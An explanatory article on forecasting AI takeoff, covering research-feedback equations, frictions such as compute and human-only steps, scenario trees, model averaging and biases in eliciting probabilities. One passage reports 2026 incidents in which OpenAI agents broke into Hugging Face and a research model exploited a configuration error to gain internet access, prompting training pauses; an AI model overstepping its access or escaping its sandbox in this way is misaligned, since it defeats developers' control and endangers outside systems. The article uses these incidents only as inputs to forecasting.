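# Weighting friction scenarios and averaging across models in forecasts of AI takeoff

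## Takeoff models, frictions and structural uncertainty

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. The term also covers the economic acceleration that might follow. A takeoff model is a set of equations that projects AI progress or economic growth from assumptions about research, compute (the hardware that trains and runs AI systems) and automation. Forecasters use these models to estimate, for example, how many months it would take for AI progress to become ten times faster than it is today.

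Takeoff models give different results, largely because their builders start from different equations, and most models leave out things that could slow progress. Forecasters respond by weighting scenarios that range from no obstruction to severe constraint, and by averaging the results of models that differ in form. Both methods require understanding what a takeoff model does and how it can be wrong.

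### The basic research equation

The simplest takeoff model has one equation. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Both Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the current level of technology. For AI, modellers usually take A to be software efficiency, meaning how much a system can do with a given amount of compute. The left side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the scale.

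The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If β = 0, a fixed research staff improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β = 1, the same staff adds the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

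The model therefore takes a starting level of technology, a path for research labour and values for δ, λ and β, and produces a curve of A against time. The forecaster then reads the quantity of interest from that curve.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). With a fixed number of human researchers and β above zero, this rate falls as A rises. It holds steady only if the research workforce keeps growing. If the workforce grows at a constant rate, technology's growth rate settles at λ/β times that rate. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cunningham and colleagues use the same relation to measure r, dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This method works only while efficiency grows at a roughly constant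 rate.

Now let AI supply the labour. The amount of AI labour is compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which software uses it, so L = C · A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). If compute stays fixed, A is the only thing on the right that changes. When λ is larger than β, the exponent λ−β is positive and each improvement in software raises the growth rate of the next. This is the same as saying that r exceeds 1. At r = 1 growth is exponential, and below 1 it fades. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the name software intelligence explosion to the accelerating case, in which AI progress feeds on itself with compute and human labour held fixed. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. His r passes 1 at the same point as λ/β, but the two numbers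 differ whenever β is not 1.)

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in this version of the equation, so λ−β is 0.39. Each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. A tenfold rise in the growth rate needs about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, their estimate of the current pace for training efficiency, the tenfold rise takes roughly 17 months.

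The result depends heavily on the two exponents, which average the central estimates for three subfields of AI research in Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Those estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% credible intervals reach below 1, where the acceleration disappears. The value of λ, 1.40, is also odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas Ord treats λ as at most 1 because extra researchers duplicate some of each other's work. A bias that Chan and colleagues point out may explain this. The data come from years in which compute grew quickly alongside research staff, so the estimates may overstate researchers' contribution by including gains that came from hardware. They also list omissions with the opposite effect, such as improvements made to a model after its initial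 training.

A value of r above 1 also applies only to full automation, when AI does all the research, so it does not mean that progress is already feeding on itself. Cunningham and colleagues derive a separate threshold for present conditions. For progress to feed on itself now, a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of model ability, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents arrived is 9%, and they think it has been rising.

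### Frictions

A friction is anything that slows takeoff and that a given model leaves out. The main candidates for the basic equation are these:

- **Compute for experiments.** Researchers test ideas by running them on hardware, so a fixed stock of chips may limit what even a very large AI workforce can find out.
- **Data.** The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support the present rate of progress past 2028, according to an estimate that Chan and colleagues cite, and in fields such as biology the substitutes may depend on slow or costly real-world feedback.
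- **Tasks that only humans can do.** If AI handles most steps of research but not all, the remaining steps set the pace.
- **Processes that take time.** A large training run can last three months or more, whatever the ability of the system that planned it.
- **Politics and regulation.** Governments can slow deployment even when the technical conditions for acceleration hold, a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues raise but keep outside their equations.

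Chan and colleagues put diminishing returns first in their list of frictions, but the basic equation already includes diminishing returns as β and the crowding of researchers as λ. Whether something counts as a friction therefore depends on the model. A forecaster who runs the basic equation and then lowers the result because "ideas get harder to find" counts the same effect twice. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and omit a friction, since the equation has no term for experiments and an unadjusted run in effect assumes that they require no resources.

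### Wrong numbers and wrong equations

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about which numbers to put into a given set of equations. Forecasters usually handle it with a Monte Carlo run, in which a computer draws the uncertain numbers at random many thousands of times, solves the equations for each draw and collects the results into a distribution. Suppose a forecaster draws r from a range of about 0.73 to 2.09, the narrowest of the three intervals from Ho and Whitfill, and holds β at 1.01. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes about a fifth longer than the last at the bottom of the range, and less than half as long at the top. The resulting distribution will be wide and will look like a full account of the forecaster's uncertainty, even though every draw uses the same equations.

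But the Monte Carlo run varies r while using the same equation in every draw. Research labour is always the only input that can run short, and whenever r is above 1 the curve climbs to infinity at some finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally; modellers assume that the equation stops fitting before then. The run cannot show when the equation stops fitting or what happens afterwards.

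Structural uncertainty is not knowing which equations, variables or feedbacks are right. The treatment of compute is a good example. Economists often combine two inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, in which a parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can stand in for the other. With equal weight on experimental compute E and labour L, and both set to 1 today, research input is

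R = (½·E^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits R, however plentiful the other is. If ρ = −0.2 and E stays at 1, the labour term shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, and R approaches (½)^(−5), which is 32. The online essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* reports nearly the same ceiling for this value of ρ, with an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers speeding up software progress by a factor of about 30. In the basic equation, the same supply would make progress infinitely fast for any λ above zero, so no draw of λ or β can produce the ceiling of 30.

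Data may not show which form is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fits two different CES models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. On Chan and colleagues' reading of the evidence, a software intelligence explosion is not possible if useful experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, and nobody yet knows whether they do. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The conclusion therefore depends on an assumption about how experiments scale, which the modeller has to make before estimating anything.

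The form of the equation also matters in how it treats time. The basic equation treats improvement as continuous, but real AI systems improve in steps that each take time. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time and proves that the curve cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. He illustrates this with a model Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. If no doubling can take less than three months, about the length of a long training run today, the first four doublings still take three years and nine months, but after that speed doubles every three months and the growth rate stops rising. This steady exponential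 growth is still extremely fast, but it gives a finite forecast for the fifth year, which the original model does not.

Modellers can turn some structural uncertainty into parameter uncertainty. Once they have written down a CES function, for example, they can draw ρ at random like any other uncertain parameter. This is worth doing where possible, but it helps only with alternatives that somebody has already thought of and can fit into a common equation. Cunningham and colleagues, whose model is among the richer ones, still acknowledge that they may have specified it wrongly.

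### Scenario trees, ensembles and the mixture formula

A scenario tree represents frictions as a branching set of questions, such as whether experimental compute runs short or whether governments restrict automated research, with a probability on each answer. Each path through the tree is a complete scenario. The forecaster works out what takeoff would look like in each scenario, often by running a single model with inputs or limits changed to match the scenario's conditions.

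An ensemble is a set of models with different equations, run on the same question to account for structural uncertainty. One model might use the basic research equation, another a CES function, and a third a fixed generation time. A forecaster can combine an ensemble with a scenario tree by running every model under every scenario.

Both end in the same formula:

p(y) = Σ w_k · p(y given k)

Here y is the outcome, k is a scenario or model, p(y given k) is the probability of y under k, and w_k is the weight of k in the combined forecast. The weights are never negative and sum to one. The combined forecast is a mixture, the weighted sum of the separate probability distributions. For example, y could be a tenfold speed-up within two years of full automation. If one scenario has weight 0.3 and gives y a probability of 60%, and the only other has weight 0.7 and gives it 10%, the probability of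 y in the mixture is 0.18 + 0.07, or 25%.

In a well-built tree, the weights are ordinary probabilities. The scenarios are mutually exclusive and cover every case, so w_k is the probability that scenario k occurs. The weights in an ensemble of models are harder to interpret. Hardly anyone believes that one of the available takeoff models is the true one, and if none is, it is unclear what a weight of 0.3 on a model is the probability of.

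The formula does not determine the weights. They may come from historical frequencies, expert judgement, a model's track record or a decision to weight all members equally, and each choice needs its own justification. It is also unclear whether data can change them. Bayes' rule can revise a probability in light of evidence, but applying it requires the probability that each model assigned to the observations, and many takeoff models assign no such probability to anything yet observed. The width of the result also needs interpretation, because two models that use the same estimate of r may agree closely because they share its errors, while a wide mixture may reflect little more than which equations people happened to write down.

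## Building a tree of friction scenarios

A forecaster builds a scenario tree by starting with the outcome and then looking for frictions that could change it. Seismologists have built similar trees, which they call logic trees, since the 1980s. Because nobody knows which models of faults and ground motion are right, they use these trees to estimate how often shaking at a given site will exceed a given level. A friction tree has to meet the same conditions as a seismic one, and seismologists have documented many of the ways such trees fail.

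### The outcome and the start date

The first step is to fix one measurable outcome and a date. "An intelligence explosion happens" is too vague, and Chan and colleagues concede that the term is tricky to define precisely. "AI progress becomes ten times faster" is better, but it doesn't specify which kind of progress counts. According to figures they cite, the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. Two forecasters could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the tenfold speed-up had happened.

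Training efficiency has a clearer baseline, the 4.5-month doubling time from the previous section. At ten times that pace, the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability would halve about every two weeks and fall roughly a hundredfold in three months. This section and the next two use an invented example in which the outcome is that this compute falls a hundredfold within a three-month period ending no later than 24 months after a start date.

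The start date needs the same care. If some research steps stay with people, which is one of the frictions in question, full automation never comes and a period defined as "within two years of full automation" never begins. The example instead starts the period when AI systems first do 90% of the research work at any leading developer, measured by the hours that skilled people would have needed. The choice of measure makes a large difference. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, but that the share of research and development work they completed with only high-level human supervision was 26% in August. A calendar date would avoid the problem, but it would mix uncertainty about when automation arrives with uncertainty about how fast progress accelerates afterwards.

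### Choosing the frictions

The next step is to list candidate frictions, which depend on the outcome being forecast. Compute, data, human-only tasks and long training runs all affect the pace of software progress. A forecast of economic growth needs to include other frictions. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) observes that low forecasts of AI's effect on GDP assume slow adoption and saturated demand. Neither would directly stop a developer from finding cheaper ways to train models.

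The forecaster then keeps only the frictions that would change the outcome. A simple test is to run the model without a friction and again with it at its worst plausible level. The frictionless run in the previous section took about 17 months, seven months under the example's limit, so the forecaster can drop a friction that adds three weeks at worst.

Long training runs pass the test. If a run takes three months and all progress comes from new runs, each run has to double efficiency six or seven times to produce the outcome. Developers could get around this by improving the same model repeatedly after its initial training, or by making training more efficient, which shortens the run needed for a given level of ability. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either method can go, so long training runs stay on the list of frictions.

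Seismologists show the results of this kind of test in a tornado diagram, a bar chart with one bar for each question in the tree. Each bar's length shows how much the result moves when the answer to that question changes, and the longest bars go at the top. *Deaggregation of Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard* (Powers, Shome and Petersen, 2017) includes such diagrams for 40 sites in California. The estimated hazard depended heavily on the choice of ground-motion model and only a little on the assumed size of the largest possible earthquake away from known faults.

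Testing frictions one at a time can miss small delays that matter together, though. Five delays of two months each would all fail the test, because none uses up the seven months to spare, but together they would add up to ten. The small frictions are worth testing again as a group before discarding them.

### Putting numbers on the levels

Each remaining friction needs numerical levels. The California earthquake model has three branches for the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more: 6.5, 7.9 and 9.6. If the branches had been labeled only "low", "medium" and "high", nobody could have checked them or put them into an equation. The word "severe" has the same problem in a friction tree, because one forecaster may use it to mean that progress doubles in speed and then stalls, and another that progress stops.

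In the example, experiment compute "binds" if an unlimited supply of AI researchers, limited to the chips available at the start date, would make software progress less than thirty times faster. In the CES function from the previous section, with equal weights and with progress proportional to research input, this corresponds to a ρ below about −0.2.

A ceiling below ten almost rules out a tenfold speed-up, so a branch that split at ten would do little more than restate the outcome. At ρ = −0.2, a tenfold rise in research input is still possible if research labour grows about 800-fold. An increase that large may be feasible. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's, while leading developers now employ thousands.

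The second friction, human-only steps, "remains" if at least 5% of the research work, measured in the same hours as before, is still work that AI systems cannot do a year after the start date. If people do that 5% no faster than today, and nobody can skip it, research can become at most 20 times faster. Chan and colleagues know of no empirical data on which tasks are likely to resist automation, although they mention that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

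A branch with a numerical boundary still covers a range of values. Bommer (2012) points out in *Challenges of Building Logic Trees for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that the branches and their weights must together represent an underlying continuous distribution. The "compute binds" branch includes both ρ = −0.25, where the ceiling is 16, and ρ = −2, where it is 1.4. Running the model at a single value of ρ would hide this difference, so the forecaster should draw many values from the branch.

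### How frictions combine

When frictions occur one after another, their delays add up. If every new generation of models needs a three-month training run and then a two-month safety review, a generation takes at least five months. When frictions limit the same flow of work, the tightest one determines how fast the work proceeds.

Suppose scarce compute alone would cap the speed-up at 30 times and human-only steps alone would cap it at 20. If many projects run side by side, the laboratory as a whole can go at most 20 times faster, and buying more chips won't raise that limit. But if each advance has to go through experiments and then human-only steps before work on the next can begin, the waiting times add up. A thirtieth of today's time plus a twentieth is a twelfth, so the cap is 12, which just barely permits a tenfold speed-up. A forecaster who applies a separate percentage penalty for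 each friction will usually get neither 20 nor 12.

Frictions are also correlated. A war that disrupts the supply of chips, for example, makes a compute shortage more likely. Suppose a forecaster gives the war and the shortage a probability of 30% each. If they were independent, the probability of both would be 9%. If war raises the probability of a shortage to 70%, the probability of both is 21%. The tree should therefore put the probability of a shortage at 70% on the branch with a war and about 13% on the branch without one, which keeps the overall probability at 30%. It is easy to use 30% on both branches by mistake, which makes the combined scenario look less than half as likely as it is.

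If the conditional probabilities are all consistent, the order of the questions does not affect the probability of an end point, but it does affect how hard the conditional probabilities are to judge. Causes should normally come before effects, because most people find it easier to estimate the chance of a shortage after a war than the chance that a war caused a shortage. Questions that can make others irrelevant should also come early.

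### Exclusive and exhaustive branches

When the weights are probabilities, the mixture formula is the law of total probability. As Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva explain in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, the law requires branches that are mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so that exactly one path through the tree is true. (Seismologists disagree about what the weights in their own trees mean.) If two branches overlap, the forecaster counts some futures twice, and any future that no branch covers gets no probability.

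Scenarios often overlap when a forecaster borrows them from different sources. O'Neill and colleagues plot five paths for world GDP per person, each derived from a different study. One is an intelligence explosion and another is human extinction. Extinction could follow an intelligence explosion, so the paths are not mutually exclusive, and a forecaster cannot divide a probability of one among them.

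Sometimes the overlap is harder to see. The California tree treats four models of how fast faults slip as exclusive alternatives. Powers and colleagues warn that they may not be, since choosing one model applies its slip rates to every source at once. Experiment compute has the same problem, because a shortage may limit research on initial training but not research on later improvements to the same model. The example avoids this by defining the ceiling for software progress as a whole.

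Exhaustiveness is the harder condition to meet. *Logic-trees*, a guide to the widely used earthquake hazard software OpenQuake, says that exhaustiveness presumes comprehensive knowledge of the uncertainty, which nobody can assume in advance. In *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Bommer and Scherbaum doubt that a real tree can satisfy either condition.

Yes-or-no questions cover every possible answer to each question, but the set of questions does not cover every possible friction. Even if compute is plentiful and AI can do every research task, progress could still stall for lack of data, so it would be wrong to label that end point "no friction".

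The tree therefore includes a residual branch for cases that the listed scenarios miss. This branch needs a definition too. In the example, a future belongs there if something outside the two listed frictions moves the date of the outcome by at least six months in either direction. The example takes the supply of chips as given, but AI systems might design much better chips or automate their production, and takeoff would then be faster than any listed scenario allows. No equation describes the residual branch, so the forecaster has to use judgement to give it a broad distribution, which should include fast outcomes as well as slow ones.

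### Pruning the tree

A tree grows quickly as frictions are added, and five frictions with three levels each give 3^5, or 243, end points. The obstacle is usually the number of judgements rather than computing time, because a computer can solve the basic research equation almost instantly. The full tree has 121 branching points, and each needs two probabilities, since the third is whatever makes them sum to one. The forecaster would have to supply 242 probabilities, most of them for combinations that nobody has studied.

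Seismic trees are often far larger. California's has 1,440 end points without ground motion and 21,600 with it. OpenQuake's guidance is to run every path only when a tree has at most a few tens of end points, and to sample paths at random when it has more. Sampling reduces computing time, but modellers still have to judge how to weight the branches. The California modellers keep those judgements manageable by giving each question one set of weights, regardless of the answers to the others. This is safe only when the questions are independent. Powers and colleagues were working on a sampling method to account for correlations between branches.

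There are several ways to make a friction tree smaller:

- **Remove questions with little influence.** Preliminary results for California suggest that modellers could collapse parts of the tree and get nearly the same estimate of uncertainty.
- **Use fewer levels.** Two levels instead of three reduce the 243 end points to 32.
- **Stop a branch early.** If a compute shortage already caps progress at twice today's pace, the length of training runs no longer matters there.
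- **Merge end points that lead to the same outcome.** The merged end point takes the sum of their probabilities.

Deleting an unlikely end point and rescaling the rest makes the remaining scenarios more probable for no good reason. The end point should instead be merged into a neighbouring scenario or the residual branch. Only impossible combinations can be deleted outright.

### The UK's AI 2030 scenarios

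The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a careful set of scenarios that does not form a probability tree. The office first developed scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five critical uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and set two extreme outcomes for each, giving 32 combinations. The team then compared the outcomes in pairs and removed inconsistent combinations, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

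For the 2026 edition, the office added labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. AI progress slows in "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", which both score 1 for capability. In "Slow Burn", it slows because of limited compute, limited data and the limits of current architectures, while in "Open Frontier" a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains. Progress continues in "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", and in "Take-Off" AI systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 onwards.

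The comparison of every outcome with every other is worth copying, as a crude form of conditional probability in which each combination is either possible or impossible. The five scenarios can't be assigned probabilities that sum to one because, according to the Government Office for Science, they are not mutually exclusive and the real future will contain elements of each. The Office also states that estimating their likelihood was outside its scope. The experts picked the five for contrast, and the combinations they discarded may be just as likely. These are not faults in scenarios meant for testing policies, but a forecaster would do better to start from the three trajectories (slowed, continued or taken off by 2030) and add numerical boundaries and a residual branch.

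The office also excludes any policy intervention by the UK government, because its readers are the people who would intervene, and they need to see what would happen without intervention before they decide what to do.

### Pauses and other decisions

The same reasoning applies to a pause in AI training, which would slow takeoff but happens only if somebody chooses it. Suppose a developer's board commissions a forecast to help it decide whether to pause. The board needs two forecasts, one with the pause and one without, rather than a single forecast that gives the pause a 20% probability. An investor with no influence over the board can reasonably treat the pause as an uncertain event and give it a probability.

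Publishing a forecast of explosive progress may also make a government more likely to order a halt, which would make the forecast wrong. Stating the forecast as conditional on no halt avoids this problem.

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 involved both chance and choice. In August the company disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until smaller tests provided more evidence of alignment. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The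 Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The escape in September was a chance event that led to a decision to stop training. The length of the pause then depended partly on how many flaws the engineers found, which was also a matter of chance. A useful tree separates chance events from decisions. It could condition on a rule, such as "the developer stops training after every escape and restarts once it has fixed the cause", and assign probabilities to the number of escapes and the time that repairs take. More pauses are possible, as OpenAI itself acknowledged, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей после серии инцидентов*.

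The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, which is short compared with the example's seven spare months. If pauses continued at that rate, two every three months, they would take up about 200 days in 24 months, nearly all the spare time. This overstates the loss, because the first pause covered only part of OpenAI's training and rivals could carry on. But some effects outlast a pause. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers. A decision to tighten security may therefore make a compute shortage more likely, so the probability of a shortage should differ between the two branches of that decision.

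The example conditions on no government halt and no more than three months of voluntary pauses in total at the developer concerned. Anyone considering a longer pause would need a second tree.

### The example tree

With the decisions fixed, the example has two questions and four end points, plus the residual branch:

```
Does something unlisted move the outcome by six months or more?
|
+-- yes: RESIDUAL BRANCH
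|
+-- no: Does experiment compute bind?
        |
        +-- no: Do human-only steps remain?
        |       |
        |       +-- no:  A. Neither friction
        |       +-- yes: B. Human-only steps alone
        |
        +-- yes: Do human-only steps remain?
                |
                +-- no:  C. Scarce compute alone
                +-- yes: D. Both frictions
```

Compute comes first because it probably affects the answer to the second question. When a laboratory can run only a few large experiments, choosing the right ones matters more, and that judgement may be one of the last skills AI systems master. Plentiful compute would let them try more ideas and depend less on judgement. The forecaster therefore has to answer the question about human-only steps twice, once for scarce compute and once for plentiful compute.

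For A, the forecaster can use the basic research equation unchanged. For B, the equation needs a cap of 20 or lower, depending on how much of the work stays with people. For C, the forecaster replaces the equation's research input with the CES function and draws ρ from values below −0.2. D requires both changes, and the forecaster must also decide whether human steps and experiments delay each other or only limit the same flow of work. With caps of 20 and 30, the combined cap is 12 if they delay each other and 20 if they only limit the same flow.

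## Assigning probabilities to the scenarios

Each end point of the example tree needs a probability before the forecaster can combine them. No AI takeoff has happened yet, so the forecaster can't count how often takeoffs run short of compute. The probabilities have to come from judgement, estimates of the parameters in a takeoff model, or a rule such as giving every scenario the same probability. The choice of method matters a great deal because people give the same scenario different probabilities depending on how the tree is drawn.

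### Where the numbers can come from

The simplest rule splits probability equally. It needs no information, but the result depends entirely on how the tree is laid out. In the example, an equal split across the five end points gives each 20%, while an equal split at every fork gives the residual branch 50% and the other four 12.5% each. Three of the four listed scenarios contain a friction, so frictions receive three-quarters of the listed probability either way. That share results only from the tree having two yes-or-no questions about frictions, and a third would raise it to seven-eighths.

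In direct judgement, forecasters look at all the end points together and assign a probability to each. This is quick and lets them use knowledge that isn't in any equation. But they have to compare complete futures all at once, which is difficult with five end points and infeasible with 243.

It is usually easier to estimate a probability for each of the tree's questions in turn and multiply the probabilities along each path. Each estimate must assume that the earlier answers on the path are true, and small errors compound. If a frictionless takeoff requires five conditions, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 59%. A cautious forecaster who says 80% every time gets 33%, although each estimate is only ten percentage points too low.

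Averaging a panel's answers reduces the effect of individual mistakes, provided that the panellists know the subject and answer independently, but it doesn't correct mistakes they share. The order of the arithmetic also matters. Suppose one panellist gives scarce compute a probability of 20%, and human-only steps 50% if compute is scarce, while another says 80% and 90%. Their probabilities for both frictions together are 10% and 72%, which average 41%. Averaging each answer first and then multiplying gives 50% × 70%, or 35%. The organiser should average the panellists' probabilities for the combined scenario, because averaging each answer first ignores that the panellist who thinks scarce compute is more likely also gives human-only steps a higher probability if compute is scarce.

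When a scenario's boundary is the value of a parameter, the forecaster can calculate the scenario's probability from a distribution for that parameter. In the example, compute binds if ρ, the parameter for how easily labour can replace experimental compute, is below about −0.2. A forecaster who considers every value from −0.5 to 0.1 equally likely would therefore give compute a 50% chance of binding. This method is less objective than it looks, because the result depends on how the parameter is expressed. Economists often describe the same property by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), which runs from 0.67 to 1.11 over the same range. If the forecaster instead considers every elasticity in that range equally likely, the probability falls to 37.5%. Both figures also assume that the CES equation is correct.

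### How the layout of a tree changes the answers

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied the effect of missing branches. They gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for everything else. Participants estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged to each branch, and put an average of about 8 in the seventh.

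Other participants saw a tree that omitted the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "everything else", so its share should have risen to about 47%, the total the first group had given them. It rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics did better but still gave "everything else" about 22% when it should have received 44%.

A friction tree's residual branch has the same weakness as an "everything else" category. If the diagram doesn't list a shortage of training data, forecasters will probably give that shortage too little weight, even if they would name it immediately when asked what else could go wrong.

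Tversky and Koehler's explanation in *Support Theory* (1994) is that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. A description A has a degree of support s(A), and the judged probability of A rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Splitting A into its parts tends to raise its support, because the details bring to mind possibilities that the general description did not. Stanford students gave a 58% probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%.

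A forecaster can inflate the probability of a friction by describing it in detail. For example, forecasters will probably assign more total probability to three branches for export controls, power shortages and slow data-centre construction than to one branch for scarce compute.

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen report five studies in which people's probabilities leaned towards equal shares over whatever categories the question offered, even when the categories were ranges of a number, such as a stock index. Forgotten causes cannot explain that result, because moving the boundary between two ranges doesn't hide any causes. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little. People who knew more about the subject showed less of the bias, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed some.

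### Regrouping the branches and asking again

If the answers depend on the grouping, the forecaster can measure the problem by changing the grouping. Fox and Clemen's explanation suggests a simple formula for the stated probability of an event:

stated probability = λ · (k/n) + (1−λ) · b

Here n is the number of branches offered, k is the number of them that make up the event, and b is the probability the person would give if the layout had no influence. The weight λ measures how strongly the person's answer is pulled towards giving each branch an equal share, and is unrelated to the λ in the research equation. A person who answers the same question under two groupings gives two equations, enough to solve for λ and b.

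In the example, the forecaster first splits probability between the residual branch and the listed scenarios as a whole, and gives the residual 29%. Later the forecaster splits it among the residual branch, the scenarios in which compute binds, and those in which it doesn't, and gives the residual 24%. The equal share fell from 1/2 to 1/3 and the answer fell by 5 percentage points, so λ is 0.05 divided by 1/6, or 0.3. In the second answer, the pull toward the equal share is 0.3 × 1/3, or 0.10. Subtracting it leaves (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.7, so b is 20%.

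The calculation assumes that λ is the same in both groupings and that the forecaster doesn't repeat a remembered answer. Leaving some weeks between the two versions makes repetition less likely, and a panel's organiser can give the versions to different people. The formula also covers only one of the biases. For it to explain the fault-tree experiment alone, λ would have to be slightly above 1, which would mean that the participants ignored their own beliefs completely. They clearly didn't, since their answers on the full tree ranged from about 5% for vandalism to 26% for the battery. Leaving causes off the diagram must therefore have had a separate effect.

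Asking a yes-or-no question biases the estimate for the residual branch up towards 50%, while the lack of named causes biases it down. The forecaster should therefore also list some things the branch contains, such as a shortage of data or much better chips designed by AI systems, and estimate the probability of each. A total far above 20% is a reason to raise the branch's probability or give the largest item its own branch.

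The example keeps 20% for the residual branch. If nothing unlisted intervenes, compute has a 50% chance of binding. Human-only steps remain with a probability of 50% when compute is plentiful and 75% when it is scarce, because scarce compute makes the choice of experiments more important. Multiplying along the paths gives:

| End point | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Residual branch | 0.2 | 20% |
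| A. Neither friction | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 20% |
| B. Human-only steps alone | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 20% |
| C. Scarce compute alone | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 | 10% |
| D. Both frictions | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 | 30% |

These numbers are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic.

### Economists' probabilities for AI progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts of this kind for AI's effect on the American economy. They asked people to estimate the probability of each of three scenarios, economic growth in each scenario, and growth overall, which lets readers check whether the answers are consistent.

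Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and 147 completed it, or about 3%. After removing people who did not meet their criteria, they had 69 economists and 52 AI experts, the latter from AI companies and policy institutes. They also surveyed 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who have been exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts were paid $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers by experience and region.

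The scenarios describe what AI systems can do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone has put them to use. A capability counts only if it is as cheap and reliable as human work.

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells.
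- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can compress years of research into months or days.

The economists' answers were as follows. Growth is the annual average for the five years before each date, and the growth figures are medians.

| Scenario | Mean probability | GDP growth to 2030 | GDP growth to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
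| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Overall forecast | – | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Individual forecasts varied widely around the averages. The middle half of the economists gave the slow scenario between about 17% and 60%, and the rapid one between about 7% and 20%. The public came closest to equal shares, with 41% for slow, 41% for moderate and 18% for rapid. Based on Fox and Clemen's results, we would expect this from the group that knows least about the subject, though members of the public may just hold different views. Only a second survey that grouped the scenarios differently could separate the two explanations.

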